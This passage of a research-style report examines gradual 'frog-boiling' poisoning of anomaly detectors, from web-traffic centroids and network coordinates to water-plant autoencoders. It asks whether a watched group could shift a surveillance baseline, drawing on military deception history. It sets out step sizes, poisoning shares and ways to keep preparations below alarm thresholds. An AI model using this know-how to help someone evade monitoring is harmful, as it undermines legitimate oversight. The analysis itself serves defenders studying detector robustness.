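| 95% | 19.0 | 19.2 | 21.2 |

A loose false-alarm limit matters most when the attacker's share is small. Tolerating a 10% false-alarm rate raises the bound more than sixfold when that share is 2%, but makes little difference when it is 95%.

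The safeguard requires measuring the false alarm rate, which is easier for web traffic than for people. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate confidently. A limit of 0.5% worked in their tests. A busy web server might receive thousands of requests in 24 hours, but the depot model receives only one traffic count a week. At a rate of 0.5%, it would produce one false alarm every 200 weeks, or nearly four years.

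### When the attack fails

Kloft and Laskov's paper appears to misprint the condition under which an attacker must fail. It gives the condition as ‖**A** − **c**₀‖ < ν/(1 − ν), where **A** is the target and **c**₀ is the original centroid. This would mean that the attack fails when the target is close to the centroid, which cannot be right because closer targets are easier to reach.

The correct condition follows from the two results above. A target *d* radii from the original centroid requires a displacement of *d* − 1, and the attacker can expect at most ν/(1 − ν). On average, then, the attack fails if

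*d* − 1 > ν/(1 − ν), which is the same as *d* > 1/(1 − ν)

The printed version thus has the inequality reversed and also measures from the centre of the sphere instead of its edge. Elsewhere in the paper, Kloft and Laskov describe the condition in words with the right direction, and their calculations use the distance to the edge, so the misprint doesn't affect their results. An earlier version by Kloft and Laskov (2010), under the same title, leaves the inequality out of this sentence. (The formal statement of the false-alarm rule in the 2012 paper also seems to have its inequality reversed, though the surrounding text is clear.)

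The condition implies that an attacker needs a fraction 1 − 1/*d* of the data to reach a target *d* radii from the centre. This is 20% for a target 1.25 radii away and two-thirds for one 3 radii away.

Kloft and Laskov calculated this share for 20 kinds of attack on web servers, using requests recorded at a German research institute as the innocent data. It ranged from 5.5% for the easiest attack to 15.2% for the hardest. When they simulated these two, the easiest failed when the attacker supplied 4.5% of the data and succeeded at 6%, while the hardest failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

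The formula was therefore accurate, but even a small limit on *D* may give little protection. All 20 attacks lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the sphere. An attacker with a fifth of the data could expect to move the centroid by up to 0.25 radii, enough to bring any of them inside. Whether a limit protects anything depends on how far harmful behaviour lies from normal behaviour, which an agency might not know in advance.

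### Limiting the data to a fixed region

In Kloft and Laskov's model, the region of acceptable data moves with the centroid, so each poisoned point that shifts the centroid lets the attacker place the next one further out. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same moving-average update but restricts the attacker differently. The attacker can watch the model learn and adapt each poisoned point to the model's current state, but every such point must lie within a set distance of the true average of the innocent data, so the permitted region doesn't move.

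Suppose the set distance is one radius and the attacker supplies a share ν of the data. The average of everything the model receives can then be at most ν radii from the true average, so the expected baseline settles no more than ν radii away. When ν is 5%, this limit is almost the same as ν/(1 − ν). At 50% it is 0.5 radii instead of 1, and at 100% it is 1 radius instead of infinity. A fixed region would therefore limit the shift even in a model that learned only from the attacker, but it would also reject honest people whose routines had moved outside it.

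Bose and colleagues calculated upper bounds, which they call certificates, on the average damage that any adaptive attacker could do in the long run. When the task is estimating an average, damage means the squared error, which includes random fluctuations as well as the steady shift. They also calculated certificates for simple linear classifiers and tested them on image data with 1% to 5% of the training points poisoned. The attacks they tried always did less damage than the certified bounds.

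Such a certificate would be hard to produce for a surveillance model. The calculation needs the distribution of innocent data, and when that is unknown, Bose and colleagues suggest tuning the defences on similar datasets. They leave more complex models, including deep neural networks, to future work. The bounds also apply to long-run averages rather than individual weeks, so a model could stay within them and still be badly wrong in the week of an attack.

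### From web traffic to people

None of these papers studied surveillance of people, so applying their results to it is an inference. The most useful quantity to carry over is the attacker's share of the data.

With an own-history baseline, ν is close to 1 if the watched group is the attacker. Some of the data may come from others, such as delivery vans that visit the depot on their own schedule. But even if they made up 5% of the traffic, the limit would be 19 radii, which is too large to matter in practice. With no outside data, the formula goes back to *D* = *i*/*n*, and the baseline can move indefinitely. The false-alarm safeguard also fails, because it depends on innocent people starting to set off alarms, and an own-history baseline contains no innocent people.

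A pooled baseline is much harder to shift. If one of fifty depots is hostile and each supplies the same amount of data, ν is 2% and the baseline can move by at most 1/49 of a radius, or about 0.4 units with a threshold of 20 units. To move it by a full radius, the group would have to control half of the depots.

This protects the baseline from being moved, but the detector could still miss the group. A pooled model needs a larger radius to keep false alarms down, so a group with an unusually quiet depot could increase its traffic a good deal without leaving the sphere. That would be evasion, and the limits in this section don't apply to it.

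The size of the pool can also be misleading. Agencies may get better results by comparing like with like, for example by judging depots that work at night only against each other. If only four of the fifty depots work at night and the group runs two of them, its share of the relevant baseline rises from 4% to 50%. In BeSTAD and IBAD, the limits would protect the shared categories but not the personal profiles.

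Timing also matters, because the formula assumes that the attacker's data arrive at random among everyone else's. Suppose a group supplies 20% of a year's data, but 40 of its points arrive in a row. In a model with a memory of 100 points, those 40 could temporarily move the centroid by up to 0.4 radii, well above the limit of 0.25. To use the formula, an agency would need to know the largest share that any one source could have in a single training window, rather than its average share over the year.

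### Assumptions that may fail

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its current state. They defend this with the standard principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, and add that an attacker on the same network could collect much the same data as the model uses. A group under surveillance knows its own movements but probably not which of them the agency records, how wide the radius is or how often the model retrains. If it overestimated the radius and changed its behavior too much, the detector would reject the data and raise an alarm. The formulas therefore still hold as upper limits, but a real group would probably progress much more slowly.

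Assuming a fixed radius, by contrast, could make the limits given here too low. Many detectors set their threshold at a multiple of the recent standard deviation, which a steady rise increases. In the worked case from the beginning of this section, the rise is 0.2 per period and ordinary scatter is 1. Over a training window of 19 periods, the trend alone would raise the measured standard deviation to about 1.5, so a threshold of three standard deviations would widen from 3 units to about 4.4. The attacker would be loosening the threshold while moving the baseline.

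The calculations also assume that the attacker can place each point exactly where it moves the centroid furthest. This was difficult even on a computer, because Kloft and Laskov had to build valid web requests with the right statistical properties, and no known method efficiently finds the best match. They used approximations, and their attacks moved the centroid at about half the rate of *i*/*n* against a model that removed the old point most similar to each new one. People and vehicles also face physical limits and costs that don't apply to web requests.

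The limit of ν/(1 − ν) holds only if the average of innocent behaviour stays the same. If that average moves *m* radii towards the target, the limit becomes *m* + ν/(1 − ν). For example, if a harvest or civil unrest moved it half a radius towards the target, an attacker with 20% of the data could reach 0.75 radii instead of 0.25. Movement away from the target would lower the limit by the same amount. The model must also start from clean data, because the formulas measure displacement from the original centroid and exclude any shift before the agency began measuring.

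## Experiments with gradual poisoning of computer systems

Kloft and Laskov calculated their limits for one simple detector. Other researchers have tried slow poisoning on more complicated systems, using a live network of several hundred computers, recorded internet traffic and data from a water treatment plant. Most of these attacks worked. The water treatment results are harder to interpret because two studies with two authors in common reached nearly opposite conclusions.

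### False positions in a computer network

*The Frog-Boiling Attack*, by Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, expands a 2009 conference paper that introduced the attack under that name. The target was a network coordinate system, which file-sharing programs use to estimate how quickly any two computers can exchange messages. Each computer, or node, has a position on an imaginary map. It regularly contacts other nodes, measures the delay, and moves slightly closer to or further from them until distances on the map roughly match the delays. A node can then estimate its delay to a computer it has never contacted.

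Malicious nodes can ruin the map by reporting random positions, so earlier researchers added a filter. Each node compares incoming reports with those it has recently accepted and discards any that fall outside the usual range. The filter learns only from accepted reports, much as the centroid detector learns only from points inside its sphere.

Chan-Tin and colleagues ran this system on about 400 computers in PlanetLab, a research network. The attackers joined after 2 hours, when the map had settled, and controlled only their own replies. Each time a victim contacted an attacker, the attacker reported a position slightly closer to a distant target than before. With 5% of the nodes attacking, the median relative error in estimated delay reached 28% after 2 hours and 57% after 14, compared with less than 15% without an attack.

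The filter gave no measurable protection against the slow attack. With 11% of the nodes using that attack and the filter running, the error was 0.25. At the same point in the experiment, the error was 0.23 when 11% of the nodes reported random positions to a network with no filter.

The size of each step mattered in both directions:

| Step size (milliseconds) | Result with 11% attackers |
|---|---|
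| 2 | No rise in error for the first 4 hours |
| 5 or 10 | Error began to rise after 2 hours; with steps of 10, it reached about 0.6 by hour 16 |
| 50 or 100 | Error reached about 0.4 by hour 16 |
| 250 | The attack failed |

The 2-hour result for 5% attackers is hard to reconcile with the first row, since 2 milliseconds was the standard step in the main experiments. The 14-hour result agrees better with the rest of the paper.

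Even so, 5% of the nodes did far more damage than one might expect from Kloft and Laskov's formula. In their model, innocent data keep pulling the centroid back to the same place, but in a coordinate system honest nodes move too. A node that accepts a false position is displaced and reports its new position to its neighbours, which then move as well. Surveillance data mostly lack this amplification, because one person's recorded movements aren't calculated from another's.

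### Why trusted nodes and witnesses did not stop it

Chan-Tin and colleagues also attacked two stronger defences. One relied on trusted nodes, which made up 8% of the network in their simulations. These nodes contacted only each other, so the attackers could not influence them. The trusted nodes modelled how an honest node's errors normally behave, and ordinary nodes used the resulting settings in a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value in a series. An ordinary node rejected any report whose error was too far from the prediction.

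The trusted nodes supplied the standard for judging reports but did not check the reports. Ordinary nodes still accepted positions from one another, and the attackers' small lies stayed within the permitted range. When attackers made up 20% of the nodes and pushed two groups in opposite directions, nodes ended up 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of their own (a ratio of 1 would mean no split). The median error hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only the error would have missed the split.

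An agency could make a similar mistake if it carefully verified a few depots, used them to set the alarm threshold, and then let every other depot's model retrain on its own traffic. The threshold would be sound, but the other depots' baselines could still shift.

The other defence, a reputation system called Veracity, came closer to an independent check. Each node has seven assigned witnesses, which measure the delay to it themselves. Other nodes accept its reported position if at least four witnesses find an error below 40%. A second check uses seven randomly chosen nodes and rejects a report if accepting it would change the recipient's average error by more than 20%.

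The weakness was that the witnesses had to allow some error, because honest positions are never exact. The attackers kept each lie small enough to fit within that tolerance. The witnesses' own positions were probably moving too, which would have helped hide the accumulated change. In a PlanetLab test with 460 to 480 nodes, attackers making up 15% of the nodes drove the separation ratio to 3 in under three hours without any check failing.

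All three defences compared each report with the current state of the network, and none used a fixed reference such as a saved copy of the original map.

### Widening the normal range

An attacker can also widen the range around a baseline's centre without moving the centre much. Suppose weekly traffic at a depot averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 5, and the model raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 115. If the traffic becomes more erratic and the standard deviation doubles to 10 while the average stays at 100, the alarm threshold rises to 130. An auditor who plotted only the average would find nothing wrong. An attacker can't widen the range of a detector with a fixed radius, such as Kloft and Laskov's, but can still shift its centre.

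Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested widening on a detector for internet backbone traffic. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions can describe most of the ordinary variation. The detector treated variation along four such directions as normal and raised an alarm when too much of a measurement lay outside them.

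In a simplified example, traffic on two links always rises and falls by the same amount. On a graph with one link on each axis, the normal direction is a line at 45 degrees. A surge of 10 units on one link alone leaves about 7.1 units unexplained (10 × sin 45°). If erratic extra traffic on that link tilts the normal direction to 20 degrees from the link's axis, the same surge leaves about 3.4 units unexplained. A detector with a threshold of 5 would raise an alarm in the first case but not in the second.

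Rubinstein and colleagues used traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites and 54 links, with each link measured 2,016 times a week. Their attacker controlled one site and planned to flood a particular route. In the week before the flood, the attacker added junk traffic along that route, and the detector learned from that week's traffic. Adding more junk when the site was already busy worked better than switching it on and off at random, but it required the attacker to know the site's traffic.

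On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. That rate doubled when the junk added an average of 4% to traffic on the affected links, and rose to 24% when it added 10%. The junk also moved the centre by raising the average a little, but the tilt in the normal directions came from the variation.

A slower version, in which the added traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. If the increases compound, total traffic ended about 16% above its original level, so slowness alone doesn't explain the higher success rate. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that slow attacks needed much less junk traffic but a moderately longer poisoning period.

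Giving the detector more than four normal directions did not protect it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues later developed a defence for such detectors in *Antidote* (2009).

In pattern-of-life data, widening might look like a group whose timetable becomes irregular long before it does anything harmful. The agency could miss this if it audited only the weekly average, so it would also need to check whether its measure of ordinary variation had grown.

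### Chronic poisoning of traffic classifiers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *BEBP*, extended slow poisoning to programs that learn from labelled examples to tell normal network traffic from abnormal. The attacker knew the training data and could add to it at each retraining, but could not alter existing samples or their labels. The attacker added samples that the current model classified as normal but that lay close to its boundary with abnormal traffic. Each retraining moved the boundary further into the abnormal region.

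After 15 rounds with a poisoning ratio of 7%, accuracy fell for all six kinds of classifier on all three datasets. On Kyoto 2006+, a collection of traffic from servers at Kyoto University, accuracy fell from 93–99% to 41–57%.

These falls are probably larger than an attacker could achieve in practice. The paper's procedure adds only poison between rounds, so no new innocent traffic pulls the boundary back. If the 7% limit applied to each round separately, 15 rounds of poison would amount to about as much data as the model started with.

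### Two studies of industrial control systems

Industrial plants are a closer parallel to pattern-of-life surveillance than file-sharing networks are. Their detectors learn how related measurements normally change over time, and operators retrain the detectors because equipment and conditions change.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary readings reconstructs them well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that something is wrong. The data came from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research.

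The simulated attacker could falsify a sensor's readings and wanted the detector to accept a particular false reading later. For example, reporting a low water level in a full tank would make the plant overfill it. The attacker knew every detail of the model and its retraining schedule. Retraining used only data that had raised no alarm, so the false readings had to approach the final attack in small steps. The attacker succeeded if the retrained detector accepted the final attack without raising false alarms on normal data.

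Kravchik and Shabtai tried ten attacks from the SWaT records and got four past the detector, all at reduced size. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the unpoisoned one. They concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated", and suggested that physical laws relate the measurements so closely that it is hard to falsify one convincingly.

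By December, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) had already reported successful poisoning under the same rule that only data without alarms could enter retraining. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) then revisited seven of the original ten SWaT attacks. The table compares the results. Its last two columns show how many falsified stretches of data the simpler of the 2022 paper's two methods needed against detectors that examined 2 or 30 readings at a time.

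| False water-level reading | 2020 study | 2022 study, 2 readings | 2022 study, 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 101, slow rise | Failed | 1 | 8 |
| Sensor 301, jump to very high | Failed | 1 | 15 |
| Sensor 301, slow fall | Worked at reduced size | 3 | Failed |
| Sensor 401, drop to low | No poisoning needed at reduced size | 11 | 39 |
| Sensor 301, set to very high | Failed | 1 | 5 |
| Sensor 101, set to high | Worked at reduced size | 2 | 19 |
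| Sensor 101, drop to very low | Worked at reduced size | 1 | 32 |

The later paper does not cite the earlier one, so the reason for the difference can only be inferred by comparing their methods. The change in attack data was probably the most important. Kravchik and Shabtai used the false readings recorded at the plant, many of which were far outside the range of the detector's training data. In one attack, a sensor reported 1.814 on a scale where the highest reading in training was 1. Kravchik and colleagues did not know the true water levels during the recorded attacks, so they recreated the attacks by applying similar changes to ordinary training data. Their false readings differed from the true ones by at most the width of the normal range.

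The later detector could also only output values between −1 and 1, on a scale where normal readings lay between −0.5 and 0.5. The recorded reading of 1.814 would be about 1.3 on that scale, so no amount of poisoning could have trained the network to reproduce it closely enough to avoid an alarm.

The safeguards from 2020 also did much less against the recreated attacks. Two attacks on sensor 101 had failed against a model with four sensors but now succeeded against one with the same four. The attack on sensor 401 succeeded at a threshold of 0.1, which had blocked it before. Kravchik and colleagues also left out three of the original attacks, including two on a sensor whose false reading was more than 20 times the normal limit. Neither study changed one element at a time, so other differences in the setup may have contributed.

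If this explanation is right, the two studies are less contradictory than their titles suggest. Poisoning could make the detector accept an unusual value within or near its normal range, but not something completely unlike its training data. An agency would then have more reason to worry about preparations that look like a busier version of ordinary life than about those that involve something entirely new.

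### When the poisoned system reacts

Kravchik and colleagues also used a standard simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, because recorded data do not respond to an attack as a working plant does. The attacker falsified one sensor's readings, aiming to force a shutdown, preferably in another part of the plant and after the false readings had ended.

This was much harder because each false reading caused the plant's controllers to open or close valves, which changed other measurements and could reveal the attack or shut the plant down too soon. Kravchik and colleagues had to build one model to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict whether it would shut down. They also abandoned the more sophisticated of their two poisoning methods because the plant's reactions made that method's calculations too erratic.

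With this preparation, all four simulated attacks succeeded, using between 4 and 11 falsified stretches of data. Without poisoning, the attacks raised between 73 and 349 alerts each. With it, three raised none, and the fourth raised 71, but only immediately before the shutdown, so operators got no useful warning.

Kravchik and colleagues found that a lower threshold or a longer stretch of readings made poisoning harder. They also ran two detectors side by side, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22. On artificial data, the attacker needed 8 falsified stretches to defeat the 2-reading detector alone, 5 to defeat the 22-reading detector alone, and 62 to defeat both together. Two agencies that modelled the same depot over different periods might get a similar benefit, although nobody has tested this on surveillance data.

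### Newer detectors that keep learning

Designers still build systems that learn from new data. *METANOIA* (2025) presents an intrusion detector that updates itself to reduce the false alarms caused by concept drift. The conditions for slow poisoning therefore still exist, although recent tests have not always examined slow attacks.

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) identifies a risk in some of these systems, which store a selection of old examples and train on them again at every update. If an attacker corrupts a stored example, the model learns from it repeatedly and the damage compounds, so keeping old data protects a model only if those data are clean.

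*Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned detectors for data streams from internet-connected devices, either by changing labels or by adding noise, while a drift monitor was running. None of the monitor's alarms coincided with a sample whose label had been changed, and in one of the few noise tests with any overlap, only one alarm in 24 coincided with a poisoned sample. The poisoning rates were fixed, and as high as 40%, so these results apply only indirectly to a gradual attack. Attackers can also target drift monitors. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) reports that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them.

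*The Boiling Frog Threshold* reports simulations of drift without an attacker. At moderate levels of drift, a robot fell over within about 30 steps, but its detectors needed about 50 steps of data to raise an alarm. A surveillance detector might similarly recognise a shift only after the operation had taken place.

### From computer networks to surveillance

The attackers in these experiments could supply false data easily and often. In the coordinate system, each node updated its position every 10 seconds, or 5,040 times in 14 hours. If 5% of the nodes were malicious, about 252 of those updates would have involved a malicious node. A depot model that receives one count a week would take nearly five years to collect 252 observations, even if the group supplied every one of them. A system that recorded hundreds of phone positions a day would collect that many much sooner, but successive positions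 of the same phone are closely related, so they would not all be separate chances to move the baseline.

Kravchik and colleagues' attacker could also test each falsified stretch on the detector itself, retraining it and checking for alarms before choosing the next stretch. A group under surveillance normally cannot do this. Knowledge of the model mattered a good deal. When the defender used a different training procedure, the poison still worked in 13 of 16 cases with one alternative and 9 of 16 with another. (The paper's text gives the total as 32, but its table shows 16 initial successes.) When the defender used a different type of neural network, the poison failed in all 70 settings, although it reduced the detector's error.

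In tests on artificial data, Kravchik and colleagues found that unlimited poisoning could make their detector accept almost any attack. They considered this impractical because, over a long period, ordinary changes in the plant would undo some of the poisoning and a human operator would be more likely to notice it.

The weakness in the filters carries over to pattern-of-life detection because it does not depend on the data being digital. If an agency removed flagged weeks before retraining its model, the model would still learn from a series of changes too small to be flagged, as Chan-Tin's nodes and Kravchik's autoencoders did.

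## What changes when the data are people's real activities

A malicious node in Chan-Tin and colleagues' network could lie about its position every 10 seconds at almost no cost. A group that wants a surveillance model to treat busier traffic as normal has to drive real lorries, pay for the fuel, get its members to follow the new routine, and keep going for a period that depends on the length of the model's memory.

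In the depot example, weekly traffic rose from 100 units to 125 by the sixth month. Counting four weeks to a month, the group drove 300 extra units, equal to three ordinary weeks of traffic. Holding traffic at 125 would then require another 100 extra units a month. If the group stopped the extra trips to save money, the baseline would return to 100 a month later, because that model uses only the last month of data.

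The cost also grows faster than it does for an attacker on a network. In Kloft and Laskov's limited-memory model, moving the centroid twice as far takes twice as many false points, and each point costs about the same. A watched group pays for every unit above its old level. If its activity rises by δ per period until it is *H* units higher, the rise takes *H*/δ periods and averages *H*/2 extra units in each, so

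total extra activity = *H*² / (2δ)

Shifting the baseline twice as far costs four times as much, and shifting it half as fast doubles the cost. If an agency doubles its model's memory, the group must therefore wait about twice as long and pay about twice as much. The formula works for volumes, such as the number of trips or deliveries, but less well for changes of hour, since driving at four o'clock costs about as much as driving at three.

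Coordination is harder to quantify. The US Army's *FM 90-2*, a manual on battlefield deception, treats it as accepted wisdom that few people should know about a deception, even if that means misleading one's own forces. Any member who knows why the group is changing its routine could give the plan away, but members who don't know have little reason to put up with the inconvenience, and some will drift back to their old habits.

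### Movement

Extra trips wear out vehicles and take time from other work. They also leave traces outside the position data, such as fuel purchases, repairs and sightings by neighbours. A person can be in only one place at a time, so spending hours at a new site reduces the time spent at an old one, and a model that covers both sites records two changes.

Ordinary movement changes a good deal too. Alessandretti, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility*, studied about 40,000 people in four datasets lasting 10 to 24 months. They counted a place as familiar if someone had visited it at least twice in the previous 20 weeks and spent more than 10 minutes a week there on average. People had about 25 familiar places at any time. That number stayed steady, but the places themselves gradually changed. According to the fitted curves for three of the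 datasets, doubling the time between two observations reduced the overlap in familiar places by about 10%, 19% and 29%. (The fourth dataset gave a much steeper fall.)

A new meeting place is therefore weak evidence of anything. A steadily growing list of familiar places would be more unusual, because most people stop going to about as many places as they start going to.

The amount of travel also drifts. Chen and González (2026), in *Hybrid Work and the Restructuring of Urban Mobility in U.S. Cities*, compared 15 metropolitan areas between 2019 and 2024. By 2024, people were making about one more car trip every two days and driving about 5 km more per day, on top of the 20 to 40 km they drove in 2019. Against a fixed 2019 baseline, the average resident would look unusually mobile. The invented depot's traffic, however, rose more than ten times as fast in percentage terms. The American figures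 are also averages from a commercial model that simulates a population using surveys and device data, so they can't show how quickly individual drivers changed.

### Schedules

Changing the hour of an activity uses little extra fuel but usually involves other people. Employers, schools and suppliers keep their own hours, and someone who arrives at work a little later each week may annoy a supervisor or leave a payroll record. Some changes can't be gradual at all, because factory shifts start at fixed times, such as six or two.

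IARPA wants HAYSTAC's models to describe normal movement by time of day, day of the week, week of the year and type of person. This detail could slow baseline shifting. If a model compared each harvest week only with the same week in earlier years, the group could influence that part of the baseline only once a year. The agency would also get only one new observation a year from which to learn about harmless change.

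Individual schedules are less stable than the word "routine" implies. In *Understanding Long-Term Dynamics of Individual Metro Usage*, Wang, Urbano and colleagues (2026) followed 500 Shanghai metro riders for four years and sorted each two-week period of their travel into one of five patterns, including stable commuting, occasional use and no use. Every rider changed pattern at least once, and the four active patterns lasted between 8 and 19 weeks on average. Their model represents every change as a jump between patterns, so it cannot show whether the underlying changes were sudden or slow.

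Some changes affected many riders at once. During major holidays, the share of active riders classed as stable commuters fell from 21% to 13%. Shared changes like this are easier to explain than a change in one person's routine.

This instability is also a problem for the group. If its members' routines typically last only a few months, a planned year-long shift has to continue through several interruptions in each member's life.

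### Communication volume

Calls and messages are the activities most like the false data in the network experiments, because software can generate them at little cost. But the extra traffic also appears in the other party's records, and if members mostly call one another, the group looks more closely connected.

Email volume normally varies so much that a change in volume alone is a poor sign of an anomaly. *Long-Term Evolution of Email Networks* (Godoy-Lorite, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2015) analysed four years of email among more than 1,000 people in one organisation. If the paper's logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, its fitted curve implies that from one year to the next about half the staff either increased their email by at least 48% or reduced it by at least 33%, relative to the typical change. One year's growth in a person's total did not predict the next year's. A rise that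 continued for several years would therefore be more unusual than a single large jump, though annual totals could hide a shift lasting a few months.

The way people divide their attention among their contacts is much steadier. Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012), in *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, tracked students for 18 months as they left school for university or work. Many of their contacts changed, but each student continued to divide calls in similar proportions between the closest contact, the second closest and so on. The study had only 24 students, according to *From seconds to months* (2015), but *Multichannel social signatures and persistent features of ego networks* (2018) reports the same persistence for text messages and for calls and texts combined. Godoy-Lorite and colleagues also found this persistence in email over several years.

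People gain and lose contacts every month, so an analyst should read little into new contacts alone. It would be more surprising if someone who had always spread their calls across many people began making most of them to one person.

### Slow change after a disruption

Losing a job can produce the steady, one-directional drift that an analyst might expect from a frog-boiling attack. Centellegher, De Nadai and colleagues (2024), in *Job loss disrupts individuals' mobility and their exploratory patterns*, used location data from nearly a million people in seven US states during 2020. They compared people who appeared to have lost their jobs with people still employed on the same day, which removed some of the pandemic's effect. The longer people were out of work, the less evenly they divided their time among places, a measure that fell by almost 0.8 standard deviations. The number of familiar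 places also dropped, then began to recover slowly after about 60 days.

Centellegher and colleagues inferred job losses mainly from missing visits to workplaces. Their monthly rates had a correlation of 0.89 with unemployment insurance claims, but that doesn't show they classified each individual correctly.

Disasters can gradually shift the movement patterns of whole neighbourhoods. *ReMoE* (2026) identifies several kinds of recovery, including a slow, nearly continuous return towards the old level of movement in badly affected areas. Recovery can also produce a new pattern of movement. *Statistical Laws of Human Mobility under Large-Scale Behavioral Shock* (Amaduzzi, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues, 2026) found that when COVID-19 restrictions eased in California and Massachusetts, shorter, habitual trips recovered more than other travel. Movement had begun to fall before the mandatory orders,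 so an agency that updated its baselines on the official dates would have been late.

The California data also shrank, from about 1,009,000 users before the restrictions to 461,000 afterwards. Amaduzzi and colleagues warn that some of the apparent change may reflect who was still sharing data. An agency could face the same problem in a crisis, when it has fewer records and more reason to retrain its model.

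Going back to older data does little to correct a shifted baseline, because old records are a poor guide to what a person will do next week. Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, studied home-sensor records lasting up to 2.7 years. They tested how well 20 days of data predicted the next five, beyond what the person's average behaviour already revealed. Older stretches contained 84% to 98% less of this extra predictive information than the most recent 20 days. Software could still identify whose record it was almost as well from data 180 days old as from recent data.

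Together, these studies suggest that gradual change is too common to be suspicious by itself. However, none of them measured it against the threshold of a working detector. They also do not show how many innocent people drift as far and as fast as an attacker would have to, which an agency would need to know.

### Preparations that can become routine and preparations that cannot

Military training can recur for years without an attack, as Hamas's did before October 2023, and so can deliveries, meetings and vehicle movements. A model that keeps receiving data on these activities will learn to treat them as normal.

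Other preparations, such as handing out ammunition, moving people to their starting positions or sending families away, normally happen only when an operation is close. To make these acts part of the baseline, a group would have to repeat them within the training window, and each repetition would risk revealing their purpose. *FM 90-2* instead recommends that acts that reveal the true intention be "deferred to the last possible instant", so that an enemy who understands them has too little time to respond.

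A group that follows this advice leaves its most revealing acts out of the baseline. The model may have learned to accept 125 units of traffic a week, but its training data include no examples of families leaving on a Tuesday night. The water treatment experiments suggested a similar limit for readings completely unlike the training data.

Scarce equipment makes some acts especially hard to repeat or fake. In 1941, German planners pretended to prepare an invasion of England to hide the build-up against the Soviet Union. The fictional invasion force included eight infantry divisions, but the planners had only 5 landing barges and 10 fishing boats to carry it. According to the US Army manual, this shortage made the deception unbelievable. A group trying to make its final preparations look routine would face a related difficulty, because it would have to assemble the real equipment repeatedly.

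This protects the agency only if its data record the final acts. A vehicle counter registers a lorry full of ammunition and a lorry full of furniture in the same way. If the baseline has shifted enough for an extra lorry to count as normal, the last delivery won't be flagged either. Small operations also need fewer final preparations than an invasion does, so there may be little for any sensor to detect.

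Analysts also don't always agree on what a final act looks like. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting where military planners spent more than 90 minutes trying to define an unmistakable sign of coming war, and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Timing can also mislead. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May. Even a correct alarm may come only hours before an attack, making it much less useful than a warning weeks earlier.

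### What the group cannot see

Unlike Kravchik and colleagues' attacker, a watched group normally can't test its next step on the detector. Alarms appear on an analyst's screen, so the group can only guess from what happens next whether it triggered one.

The group learns very little from seeing no reaction, because the analysts might have dismissed an alarm or started watching more closely. Suppose the group thinks there is an even chance that its first steps raised an alarm, and that the agency reacts visibly to one alarm in five. If the group sees no reaction, the chance of an alarm falls only from 50% to about 44%.

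A deceiver with good intelligence can still be wrong about whether a deception is working. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies tried to make Germany expect an attack on Norway. Decoded German messages showed no sign of troops leaving Norway, so the Allies concluded that the plan had worked. According to *FM 90-2*, Hitler kept the troops there because he considered Norway his "zone of destiny", not because of the deception.

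After an early alarm, the agency can change the conditions the plan depends on. It might add a camera, compare the depot with independent sources or stop retraining the model. The group would then be adjusting its behaviour to a detector that no longer existed. In the earlier worked case with random variation, the group would need the analysts to dismiss about seven alarms, and it wouldn't know when those alarms had occurred.

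### What a patient group gains

A group that changes its behaviour doesn't have to forge anything. When Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker falsified one water level, readings from related sensors could contradict it. If the depot really receives more lorries, the fuel bills, drivers' phones and satellite images will all show the increase. *FM 90-2* warns that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but also notes that a deceiver can succeed "by telling only the truth". More data would confirm that the traffic had increased but wouldn't show why.

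Repetition also trains the group's own people. Drivers learn the roads, and organisers discover which deliveries arrive late. If the group would have held these exercises anyway, shifting the baseline takes no extra effort, and the formula above overstates what is needed. An organisation that trains a little more each month could even shift its baseline by accident, and its members might never know that the software had stopped raising alarms.

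## Military deceptions that made preparations look routine, 1942 to 1973

Armies exploited slow change and repetition long before anyone had software to retrain. *Deception Maxims*, a research paper prepared for the CIA in 1980, collects rules of thumb from the history of military deception. One is that people often miss small changes in what they are watching, even when they add up to a large change. The US Army adopted this rule in its deception manual, *FM 90-2*, as the basis for conditioning an enemy.

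The political scientist Robert Jervis had already proposed something similar about beliefs in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). He hypothesized that officials more easily absorb evidence against their settled picture of another country if they receive and consider it bit by bit rather than all at once. Each small conflict can go unnoticed, seem unimportant, or lead to a minor exception to the rule. When the same evidence arrives together, the contradiction is clearer and officials are more likely to rethink the whole picture. As one safeguard, Jervis suggested deciding before events occur what evidence would count against one's view. Writing down that expectation would provide a fixed reference for checking a belief, much like a fixed reference for traffic at the depot.

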